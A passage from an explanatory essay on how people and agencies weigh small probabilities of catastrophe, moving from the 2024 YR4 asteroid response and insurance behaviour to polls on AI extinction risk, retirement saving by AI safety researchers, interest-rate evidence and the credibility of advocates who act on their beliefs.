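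The system responds to lower probabilities than the table shows, because astronomers start watching long before anyone issues a warning. Computers flag an asteroid when its chance of impact is a small fraction of 1 per cent, and telescopes around the world routinely follow it up. Preparations on the ground, which can alarm and inconvenience whole regions, begin only when the chance reaches 10 per cent. The more burdensome actions mostly have higher thresholds, as they should under the formula.

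### What agencies did at 3 per cent

A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025), the first calculations gave it about a 0.05 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. On 27 January 2025 the chance passed 1 per cent. Astronomers thought the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across, several times the size of the one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people.

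IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) went out on 29 January, when the estimated chance of impact was 1.3 per cent. It was the network's first such notice for a real asteroid, and the United Nations passed the information to its member states. NASA notified the White House, the State Department, the military and the federal emergency agency, adding that this was not an exercise.

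The agencies were much slower to plan a mission. SMPAG met on 31 January, noted that the asteroid had reached the group's threshold, and concluded that it was too early to act, according to its *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* page. It said much the same on 5 February. According to Borzych, the thresholds were guidance, not orders. If planners waited until the asteroid faded from view in April or May, they would have the best available data and lose little time.

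Meanwhile the chance kept rising. On 18 February NASA's centre put it at 3.1 per cent, and two European centres put it at 2.8 and 2.3 per cent. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) announced that its figure, though lower than NASA's, was still a record for an asteroid larger than 30 metres. No new formal warning followed, because IAWN's steering committee had decided that the next one would come at 10 per cent (*20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*, 2025). Detlef Koschny, who chairs SMPAG, had told Scientific American while the odds were climbing that "for now I would not be worried".

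Koschny had good reason to expect the chance of impact to rise before it fell. Suppose new observations halve the range of places where the asteroid could be on the day. If the Earth is still inside the range, the chance of impact doubles; if it is outside, the chance falls to zero. When the range is wide and the asteroid is about equally likely to be anywhere in it, the two results are about equally likely, so the average chance is the same as before. Astronomers could expect several rises followed by a sudden drop and still be right to put the chance at 1.3 per cent in January.

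The chance dropped below 1 per cent within days, by 20 or 21 February, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 per cent on the 24th. Observatories had made hundreds of measurements by then. This cheap research, which an advocate should want before paying for a drastic precaution, changed the decision.

Waiting had a small drawback, because those spring months might have been useful if the asteroid had been on course to hit. An analysis at NASA later found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have inspected the asteroid before its next close approach, but the engineer who led the analysis said nobody could currently prepare such a mission in time.

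By June 2025 the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon had reached 4.3 per cent. Barbee, Caldwell and Harwell (2025) reported estimates that such an impact could raise the amount of fine debris in low Earth orbit to as much as 1,000 times its normal level for a few days, possibly endangering astronauts and spacecraft. NASA's asteroid office had no instructions to monitor lunar impacts. According to EarthSky, many astronomers were excited about possibly seeing one. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) says it will pass more than 20,000 kilometres from the Moon. The earlier chance of about 3 per cent that it would hit Earth had prompted a diplomatic circular, and the response to the slightly higher chance differed mainly because the asteroid might hit the Moon instead.

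In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median probability of human extinction from AI was also 3 per cent. Extinction would be a far greater loss than a ruined city, yet no international body has agreed on a probability of AI catastrophe at which it would notify governments. Part of the reason is that the asteroid estimate was better supported. Three centres calculated the odds separately and got similar answers, and everyone knew that a few more weeks of observations would probably settle the matter. Other reasons are unrelated to probability. The agencies had agreed their thresholds years before they knew which asteroid would cross them, and nobody makes money from asteroids that might hit the Earth.

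The agencies were also careful about how they presented the probability. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1 per cent chance of impact was also a 99 per cent chance of a miss. NASA said little in public at first, to avoid dramatising a risk that would probably go away, and asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit. Someone who said in January 2025 that the world should prepare for an impact would probably have sounded odd to the people responsible for those preparations.

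### How people treat small chances

Many individuals also seem to have a threshold, though no committee sets it for them. Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied disaster insurance for decades, found that many people in flood and earthquake zones went without it even when the government subsidised it. He concluded that they ignored any danger whose probability fell below some personal threshold. They had already decided that the disaster wouldn't happen to them, so they didn't compare the premium with the expected loss.

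Suppose a family has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flood that would cost it $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, so insurance at $600 a year is a bargain. But if the family ignores any risk below 1 in 50, it won't buy insurance at any price. Kunreuther suggested telling people their chance of a flood over a longer period. The same yearly risk gives the family about a 22 per cent chance of at least one flood in 25 years (1 − 0.99²⁵), which sounds worth insuring against.

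This resembles Monton's proposal to ignore very small chances, but Monton meant chances like those in Pascal's mugging, and people often see 1-in-100 chances come true. It may also explain why Fermi could call ten per cent remote.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what looks like the opposite fault, which he called probability neglect. In a 2002 article he argued that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. His evidence included an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For the same chances of a painful electric shock, the typical answers were $7 and $10, so making the shock 99 times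 as likely raised the amount by less than half.

Kunreuther's homeowners do too little about a small risk, and Sunstein's frightened citizens may do too much, but neither group responds much to the size of the probability. An advocate who persuades a listener to raise his estimate from 1 per cent to 10 per cent may find that it makes no difference to him, either because he still thinks the catastrophe won't happen or because he was already alarmed. The higher estimate should at least change his opinion of expensive precautions.

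Extinction may be too abstract to arouse the emotion that Sunstein describes. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments in which they asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people thought extinction was the worst. But only about a quarter thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second, as someone who cares mainly about future generations would.

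The answers depended on how the catastrophe and the future were described. Nearly half thought extinction was uniquely bad in this sense if the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and about three quarters did if survival would lead to a far better world than ours. The researchers concluded that people normally think about the immediate deaths rather than the future that extinction would prevent.

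Some people take this as a sign that the public undervalues preventing extinction, and on many philosophers' views it does. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports the public's view, because with 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Shulman and Thornley's programme is worth its cost even if the second step gets no special weight, so a person can share the majority's view and still have good reason to support the programme.

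### Agreeing with a policy and wanting it first

In a mid-2025 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The answers didn't include a probability, so someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably give the same answer as someone who puts it at 1 in 3.

Support for regulation is even more common. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 per cent of Americans said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, published a poll in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

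Nearly twice as many people supported the rules in Gallup's poll as told YouGov that they were concerned about extinction. Comparing different polls is risky, but these results are consistent. People can want rules because of fraud, lost jobs or stolen data, and someone who thinks extinction unlikely can still want a company to show that its product is safe. Most of the public can therefore support the same rules as the cost-benefit calculations do without accepting the same probability of extinction.

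In these questions, though, "more slowly" could mean a month or a decade, and nobody had to give up another policy in return. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost each American nearly $1,200 over ten years. Telling people that price, or asking them to choose between the programme and a hospital, would better show what they want their government to do. Early in the COVID-19 epidemic, after all, many more Americans told pollsters they were concerned than took precautions.

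Asking people to compare dangers gives a different impression. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and only 4 per cent chose AI, fewer than chose an asteroid. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids. The share choosing AI may well have risen since 2023, because AI has been in the news a great deal. But each person could choose only one cause, so the survey doesn't distinguish people who thought AI was almost as likely as nuclear war from people who never think about AI.

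The polls don't show why people rank the issue low. They may assign catastrophe a low probability, in which case better evidence about AI could change the ranking. They may also doubt that the government could do anything useful, which is a disagreement about r, or care more about the price of food this month.

### Would people accept a 1 per cent risk?

Public opinion and analysis seem most likely to differ on how much danger is acceptable in exchange for a large benefit. According to both Jones's growth model and Bostrom's first calculation, a 1 per cent risk of extinction was worth taking for what AI might bring. Häggström criticised Bostrom on his own blog, saying most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk. One of his readers couldn't see why. To this reader, a 95 per cent risk seemed extreme, but 1 per cent was "absolutely" acceptable for the chance to cure people now suffering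 from disease, and 20 per cent deserved serious thought.

Häggström replied that, in his experience, ordinary people would think such a calculation crazy. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, but said that people should at least be asked before anyone "set the world on fire". The reader suggested a study and advised him not to take the result of a referendum for granted. That advice seems right, because although the Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that people want proof of safety first, its questions didn't include the prospect of a thousand years of good health.

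The two also disagreed about the probability. Häggström thought that expecting a risk as low as 1 per cent, or even 20 per cent, took "huge amounts of wishful thinking" under present conditions. The reader asked for a calculation to support a figure above 10 per cent. Häggström said he could easily improvise one but wouldn't, because there was so much uncertainty that it would only be decoration, and he warned the reader not to conclude that the risk was therefore low. He is entitled to refuse, but a listener who distrusts unsupported numbers will find it hard to know what could change Häggström's mind.

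Agreeing on the probability would settle some of this. If both put the risk at 50 per cent, the reader would presumably join Häggström in wanting to wait, since the reader already thinks work on controlling AI should come first. If both put it at 1 per cent, they might still disagree, because Häggström thinks people should have a say in whether to take the risk. Jones's model does not address that objection. It calculates how much risk a person should accept for herself, given her tastes, whereas an AI company that went ahead would be accepting the risk for everyone, including those who had said no.

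## If advocates believe their own numbers, why do most of them live normally?

The psychologist Paul Bloom once heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that AI had a 99 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the questions. Bloom guessed that the professor's views had made no difference to how he lived, and that he didn't want to admit it.

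Bloom was relying on a common argument. If someone believed that a catastrophe was likely, she would live differently. She lives like everyone else, so she doesn't really believe it. The conclusion follows if the first premise is true, but people who use the argument seldom work out what her probability implies about how she should live. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that they treat two claims as one. It is fair to check whether someone who says the world is certainly about to end acts accordingly, but a lot of normal behaviour still makes sense for someone who says it might end at a date nobody knows.

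### How much should she save?

Suppose a woman earns all her money in the first half of her life and lives on her savings in the second half, which she has a probability p of reaching. Each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, and she cares as much about later years as about earlier ones. If her income is 1 and she saves a share s of it, her expected wellbeing is

ln(1 − s) + p ln(s)

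She should save until one more dollar would cost her as much wellbeing now as she could expect from it later. That happens when 1/(1 − s) = p/s, so

s = p/(1 + p)

Interest doesn't change the answer, because in this example it adds the same amount to her expected wellbeing whatever share she saves. The last column of the table shows the result, at zero interest, if she minds poverty more than assumed so far, which means a γ of 2 instead of 1 in the notation of Jones's growth model.

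| Chance of catastrophe before she can spend her savings | Best share to save | Best share if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |
| 95% | 5% | 18% |

Few people save half their income, because most work for longer than they are retired and many will get a state pension, so the proportional change in saving is more useful than the amount. Someone who would otherwise save $500 a month should save about $474 if she puts the chance of catastrophe at ten per cent, a difference too small for others to notice.

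The same ten per cent can justify a lot of public spending. On the cost-benefit figures given earlier, a $10 billion safety programme would pay for itself if it removed 1/34,000 of the risk. Her savings can't lower the risk. They only determine how much she can spend if she survives, which she probably will.

An advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten per cent and saves normally is doing roughly what her number implies. Bloom had a better case against the professor, because with a 1 per cent chance of surviving, the formula implies saving 1 per cent. Someone who believed that would need some other reason to build up a normal pension.

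### What they do with their pensions

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how likely they thought a catastrophe was and whether they were saving for retirement. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises their answers.

| Who | Chance of catastrophe from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless people change course | Still saves |
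| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped about ten years ago |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% over several decades | Saves more than before |
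| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | No figure, but thinks extinction possible | Unchanged |

These six people's answers show that you can't tell much about someone's retirement planning from their probability of catastrophe. Yampolskiy, who has the highest figure, still saves, and Gleave, whose figure is much lower, has changed his plans more. But six people chosen by a news organisation can't show how most worried researchers live.

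Yampolskiy explains that a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of survival, and that he would rather not be poor if he survives. By itself this would justify saving only about a thousandth of his income. His figure covers a century, though, which gives him a better argument. If the risk is the same every year, he has about a 25 per cent chance of surviving the next 20 years, and the same reasoning would justify saving a fifth of his income. According to the Greek newspaper Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), he can also afford to make the maximum contributions and doesn't care for luxuries, so saving is little sacrifice for him.

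Gleave saves more because he thinks superintelligent AI could put him out of work. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports that he has bought shares in companies that supply AI developers with computing power and memory chips. If AI matters less than he expects, he will lose money on the shares but have many years of salary to make it up. Households in the economic model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) have a related motive to save more, because the richer ones will control more of the AI that does everyone's work.

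Soares saves less than the formula suggests. At a 50 per cent chance of survival, he should still save a third. But he may think he is much less likely to reach retirement than to survive the next ten years. He also has an account from his time at Google. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* adds that he doesn't consider extinction inevitable and works full time to prevent it.

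Soares had said much the same a year earlier to Wong (2025), in The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. The article also quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who expected that if people were still around by the time he could draw a pension, everything would be automated. Tangermann's retelling for the website Futurism, *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, changed this to an expectation that humanity would no longer be around. In 2023, Hendrycks had given a more practical reason for not paying into his 401(k), an American workplace pension that penalises early withdrawals. He told Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* that he wanted to be able to get at his money in a disaster such as a war fought with AI, so he must have thought he might survive one.

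Other people have stopped saving because they expect AI to go well, or at least to transform the economy. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they weren't saving for their two children's college education. They expected AI to be smarter than most people by then, and had spent some of the money on an expensive holiday. "Most people look at us like we're crazy," Sharon said. Elon Musk has told people not to worry about retirement savings because AI will create such abundance that they won't need them. Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton business school, replied that greater wealth might not reach everyone. A decision not to save for retirement could therefore reflect an expectation of either catastrophe or abundance.

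### The case for an ordinary life

Mowshowitz advises people to go on living normally even if they think catastrophe is very likely. They should keep saving most of what they otherwise would, avoid debts other than a mortgage, and have children if they want them. A normal future might still happen, and people who aren't ready for one will worry about it. Living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month and then becomes empty. It also worries the people who love you, makes colleagues trust you less, and makes it harder to admit you were wrong. Anyone desperate for money can withdraw it early from a 401(k) retirement account for a 10 per cent penalty plus tax, and after some years the account's tax advantages are worth more than the penalty.

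Most of these are claims about psychology, and he supports them with experience instead of data. They are plausible, though, and the savings example leaves them out. It assumes that a woman who brings her spending forward enjoys it as much as she expected to. If he is right that her enjoyment would soon fall short, she should change her life even less than the formula implies.

Mowshowitz mentions that employees of the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, were famous for not paying into their pensions because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this may not have been so foolish, given how close nuclear war came, but they must still have wished they had saved.

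He thinks people can live normally and still speak out. He says you need far less certainty to warn people about a danger, or to spend your career on it, than to stake your finances on it. A ten per cent chance of catastrophe can justify a warning, but usually not a large debt. He also warns people not to wreck their own futures just to prove their sincerity to sceptics.

Some people defend an ordinary life by lowering the probability instead. They start with Ord's 10 per cent for the century and divide it by five, because detailed predictions about the distant future so often fail. That leaves 2 per cent, about twice an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and hardly anyone decides against having children because of car crashes. This may comfort someone who already thinks the danger is small, but it doesn't help anyone who still believes 10 per cent after considering how often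 forecasts fail. Dividing by five is also arbitrary, and it's unnecessary because the advice in the savings example is nearly the same at 10 per cent as at 2.

### Bets and loans

Sceptics sometimes ask advocates to bet. Because nobody could collect the winnings after extinction, the sceptic has to pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030.

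The bet is in effect a loan, and doubling the money over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 more cheaply from a bank, he would have done better to go there, whatever he thinks the chance of extinction is, because he wouldn't have had to repay the bank after extinction either. His acceptance shows some willingness to back his opinion in public, but $100 is too little to show much about his credence.

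Suppose a woman will earn as much later as she does now, and wants to borrow a little to spend today. The loan is worthwhile only if the total repayment, multiplied by her chance of surviving to make it, is less than the amount she borrows. If the loan is due in 20 years and she sees a ten per cent chance of extinction by then, she should borrow only if the interest is below about 0.5 per cent a year above inflation. With a 50 per cent chance, the limit is about 3.5 per cent. Most personal loans have higher rates than that. So a refusal to run up debts is no evidence that someone who says ten per cent doesn't believe it, and fairly weak evidence that someone who says 50 doesn't.

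Soares's figure is more extreme. An even chance of extinction within ten years would justify a ten-year loan at up to 7 per cent above inflation, and a homeowner can often borrow at a lower rate. But the calculation assumes that she repays the whole debt at the end, while most lenders want payments from the first month. Mowshowitz also asks what she will do if the debt comes due in 2033 and the world hasn't ended. If she means to repay it, she has to start preparing now, so she hasn't gained much.

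Betting on financial markets is no easier. An advocate could bet that the shares of AI companies will fall, but the companies might do very well for years before anything goes wrong, so she could lose her money even if she was wrong only about the date. Bets on events before any catastrophe, such as what AI will be able to do by next year, are much easier to settle, but they are a better test of her understanding of AI than of her sincerity.

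### What interest rates can tell us

If many people expected extinction, they would all want to save less and borrow more, and interest rates would have to rise to persuade anyone to lend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to look for signs that investors expect either doom or abundance from AI. People who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save, so both expectations should push up rates. The simplest version of their model is the Ramsey rule,

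r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is consumption growth, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. The remaining term, ρ, is how much people discount the future, and it rises with the yearly chance of extinction. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, growth of 1 per cent gives an interest rate of 2 per cent. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, the rate would be 31 per cent.

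Rates were far below that. In an earlier version, published as a forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

For extinction alone, this evidence counts much more strongly against Soares than against someone who says ten per cent. If investors in general gave extinction an even chance within ten years, the rule implies that ten-year rates would be about 7 percentage points higher. If they gave it a ten per cent chance over 20 years, rates would be about half a point higher, and they often move that much for other reasons.

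Markets may also be bad at pricing extinction. When investors misjudge a company, someone who knows better can make money by trading against them, which helps correct the price. Someone who knows that the world is about to end makes money only if other investors realise it while there is still time to spend the profits, and Mowshowitz doesn't think relying on that is a good plan.

Recent evidence has made interest rates harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. In the 2026 version, long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. On the simple theory, the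 falls would mean that investors were becoming less worried about extinction, or less hopeful about growth, just as AI was improving faster.

They don't insist on that reading, and other explanations are at least as likely. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen when the gains go to people who own risky assets, and the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend. AI might also make people less certain about their future incomes, leading them to save more as a precaution. Investors seem to take AI seriously, but nobody can yet tell from bond yields whether they expect it to kill them.

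### Does believing in doom make people care less about preventing it?

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) extends the savings example to many years and to people who care about their descendants. A woman who cares only about herself should multiply the value of spending t years from now by (1 − m)^t(1 − M)^t, where m is her yearly chance of dying and M is the yearly chance of human extinction. It makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else.

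A parent's saving should fall more when the chance of extinction rises than when her own chance of dying rises by the same amount. A dying mother may go on saving because her children will be able to spend the money, but extinction leaves no children to inherit it. If the population is stable and people care about their descendants as much as themselves, a person's own chance of dying (m) drops out of the calculation, leaving only the chance of extinction (M).

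Growiec and Prettner describe a paradox in which people who recognise the danger of extinction become more impatient and so invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. They had argued in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society invests far too little in AI safety, and they now suggest that telling people about the danger could reduce that investment further.

The effect is probably small at the probabilities most advocates give. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and its benefits come many years from now. If people raise their estimate of the risk from 1 to 10 per cent, the measure removes ten times as much risk, while their chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits falls only from 99 to 90 per cent. They should then value the measure about nine times as highly. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will work, and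 this exception is large because people have little reason to pay for measures they think will fail. Impatience is more likely to reduce spending on railways, universities and other projects that don't reduce the danger and bring benefits only if people survive it.

### Would a sincere believer turn to violence?

After the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, some people argued online that researchers couldn't really believe in such a danger, or they would be using violence to stop it. Sean Goedecke reports and rejects this argument in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*.

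The argument depends on the assumption that someone who thinks a danger is great enough must also think that anything is permitted to prevent it, and hardly anyone believes that. Many doctors hold tobacco companies responsible for millions of deaths a year but don't attack their factories, and nobody concludes that the doctors doubt the figures. The doctors think it is wrong to hurt people, and so do most people who worry about AI. If an advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten per cent used violence, she would also be certain to harm people in order to prevent something she thinks probably won't happen. If her reasoning ever seemed to justify this, she should conclude that she had made a mistake in it.

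Violence would also fail to remove the risk. Goedecke points out that nobody could destroy every data centre in the world. Many companies in several countries are developing AI, and if any stopped, the others would carry on.

Violence would also damage the advocate's own cause. Most people who want to slow AI down want laws and international agreements, which need the support of voters and officials who don't yet share their fears. An attack would give those people a good reason to regard everyone who warns about AI as dangerous, and it would probably make AI companies more secretive. Even someone who ignored the moral objection and counted only expected lives should therefore expect violence to do more harm than good, so staying peaceful is what a sincere advocate should do.

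### Working for the companies

Some people who fear AI help to build it, which is harder to explain. Goedecke says many of them think humanity can survive in the long run only with the help of superintelligent AI, provided someone learns to give it human values. They also think somebody will build it. Some expect the first system that can improve itself to pull so far ahead that its owners could stop everyone else, so they think careful people have to build it first.

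This is convenient for anyone with a well-paid job at an AI company. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, from the newsletter Internet of Bugs, objects that it turns the villains into heroes and makes any harm they do seem necessary. Mowshowitz, who shares the fear of extinction, says that people who go into AI to help usually end up making it more powerful, and warns them that they may be fooling themselves. Krueger, by contrast, has turned down lucrative jobs in the industry because of his worries about AI, according to Dagens PS.

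The argument that a careful company should join the race is convenient for that company but can still be correct, depending on how much risk the added competition creates. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful company builds superintelligent AI first and 30 per cent if a careless one does. If the careful company stays out, the careless one will win, and the risk is 30 per cent. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 25 per cent. But competition may make both companies hurry. If that adds 6 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 31 per cent, slightly worse than if the careful company had stayed out. Joining lowers the risk in this example only if competition adds less than 5 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but people inside the companies have a strong financial incentive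 to guess that competition adds little enough risk to justify joining.

Someone can rationalise her job without lying about it. She can be frightened of AI and also believe, partly because of her salary, that her work makes it safer. Goedecke thinks believers should be treated as sincere because they have been explaining their fears for two decades, since long before there was money in it. This is good evidence about Yudkowsky, who was publishing on the subject by 2008, but weaker evidence about someone who joined an AI company last year. Her pension isn't much evidence either, but a listener could ask what she would have to see at work before she resigned.

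## Does acting on the belief make a warning more persuasive or less?

A researcher who resigns over a danger gives her listeners a reason to think she means what she says, but she may also confirm their suspicion that she is odd. Most experiments on this question concern climate change, where people usually find an advocate more credible if she follows her own advice. Going to extremes adds little to her credibility, however, and acts that burden other people tend to lose support.

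### Eating the mushroom

Someone who tells you that a wild mushroom is safe could be lying. If he eats it himself, you can be much more confident that he believes it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used this example in 2009 to explain what he called credibility-enhancing displays. They are a kind of *costly signal*, an act that shows sincerity because someone who did not hold the belief would have a strong reason to avoid it. Researchers had mostly used the theory to explain religious commitment before Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues applied it to solar panels in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018).

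One study examined a campaign in 58 American towns in which local volunteers encouraged residents to install solar panels. Volunteers who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than those who hadn't.

Enthusiastic volunteers might have been more likely both to buy panels and to campaign hard. According to a near-final draft of the paper by Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, the researchers dealt with this by looking at whether each volunteer's own roof was suitable for panels. A shady roof doesn't make anyone a worse campaigner, so if volunteers with suitable roofs did better, it was probably because more of them had panels. This analysis gave the same answer.

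The team also ran three online experiments. In one, 200 people read an appeal from a volunteer and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install panels. The average was 5.06 if the volunteer had installed them and 3.97 if he hadn't.

Another experiment, with 399 people, separated what the volunteer did from what he believed. Participants imagined overhearing him say in confidence that panels were, or were not, worth having. A volunteer without panels who privately believed in them got an average of 4.89, while one who had panels but privately thought them useless got 2.46. So people seem to use an advocate's behaviour to work out what he believes, and they rely on it much less when they have better evidence. Dislike of hypocrites doesn't seem to be the main reason they discount him.

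Solar panels can pay for themselves within a few years, so a neighbour who buys them also gives you evidence that they save money. Precautions against a catastrophe usually offer no such return. The third experiment is a closer comparison because it used four unusual habits that mainly benefit other people, such as wearing a face mask in public when ill. Advocates who had the habit were still more persuasive, but the effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment (0.33 standard deviations against 0.75).

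### The climate researcher's energy bill

In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), 3,646 Americans imagined attending a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advised the audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Then someone asked how much energy he used at home. Half the participants read that he had a modest house with efficient appliances, and the other half read that he had a large house with a high energy bill.

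On a scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher's credibility averaged 0.51 and the wasteful one's 0.07. An earlier study by the same team found a similar gap, 0.55 versus 0.00. According to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), Shahzeen Attari concluded from the earlier study that climate researchers, including herself and her two co-authors, needed to make strong efforts to reduce their own emissions.

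Part of the credibility gap comes from the scale itself. One of its six statements is that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, which is obviously false of the wasteful researcher. If everyone went from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing with that statement alone, the score would rise by a third of a point.

The effect on support for government policies was much smaller. Support for five of the policies was about 0.2 points lower, on a five-point scale, when the wasteful researcher recommended them. Support for renewable energy, the most popular policy, hardly changed. Attari and colleagues also report that 69 of the 81 people who found the researcher most credible supported a carbon tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who found him least credible. But people who already dislike carbon taxes may be quicker to distrust someone who proposes one, so the 0.2-point difference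 is a better guide to how much support an advocate can gain by changing how she lives.

A researcher who has flown a lot can also regain credibility by flying less, without giving up flying altogether. In a second study, with 1,772 people, a researcher who had once flown all over the world to give talks but now flew only twice a year was about as credible as one who had always flown little.

### When a good example annoys people

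People can also resent an advocate whose behaviour is better than theirs. In 2012 the psychologists Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters what words came to mind when they thought of vegetarians, and 47 per cent gave negative ones. The more a participant expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative the words were. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians less favourably if they first imagined what vegetarians thought of them. Minson and Monin called this "do-gooder derogation", and it occurred even though no vegetarian had criticised the participants.

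Faunalytics' *U.K. Politicians Hesitate To Show Off Low-Carbon Behaviors* describes research suggesting that politicians who take trains or eat less meat could gain credibility, but might also make voters feel judged.

Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, looked for both effects in one experiment. They analysed answers from 2,204 Americans who had read about Katherine Branner, described either as a scientist giving a talk or as a neighbour stopping to chat. Branner encouraged them to look into a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10 per cent more than the usual one, and her own habits varied between versions of the story. The wasteful Branner's home was among the least efficient 5 per cent, and she ate a lot of meat. The moderate Branner had bought the plan and cut down on meat, and she avoided flying when she could. The strict Branner's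 home was in the top 1 per cent for efficiency, and she never flew or ate meat or cheese.

| Branner's way of life | Credibility as scientist (−1 to +1) | Credibility as neighbour (−1 to +1) | Interest in the plan, scientist (1 to 5) | Interest in the plan, neighbour (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Moderate | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Strict | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

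The strict Branner was no more credible than the moderate one and seemed to arouse slightly less interest in the plan. The difference in interest could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09), so the experiment is better evidence that strictness doesn't help than that it does harm. More sacrifices probably won't make an advocate more persuasive if she has already taken the obvious precautions.

The wasteful scientist lost much more credibility than the wasteful neighbour. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people hold experts to a higher standard. If this applies to AI, a safety researcher at a large company has more to lose by seeming inconsistent than a worried member of the public.

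### When other people pay

Protesters who block a road show that they care, but they disrupt other people's lives to do it. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments on protests for various causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or damaged property than when they protested more moderately. In five of the six experiments, people also became less favourable to the cause itself. They thought the extreme tactics were immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters.

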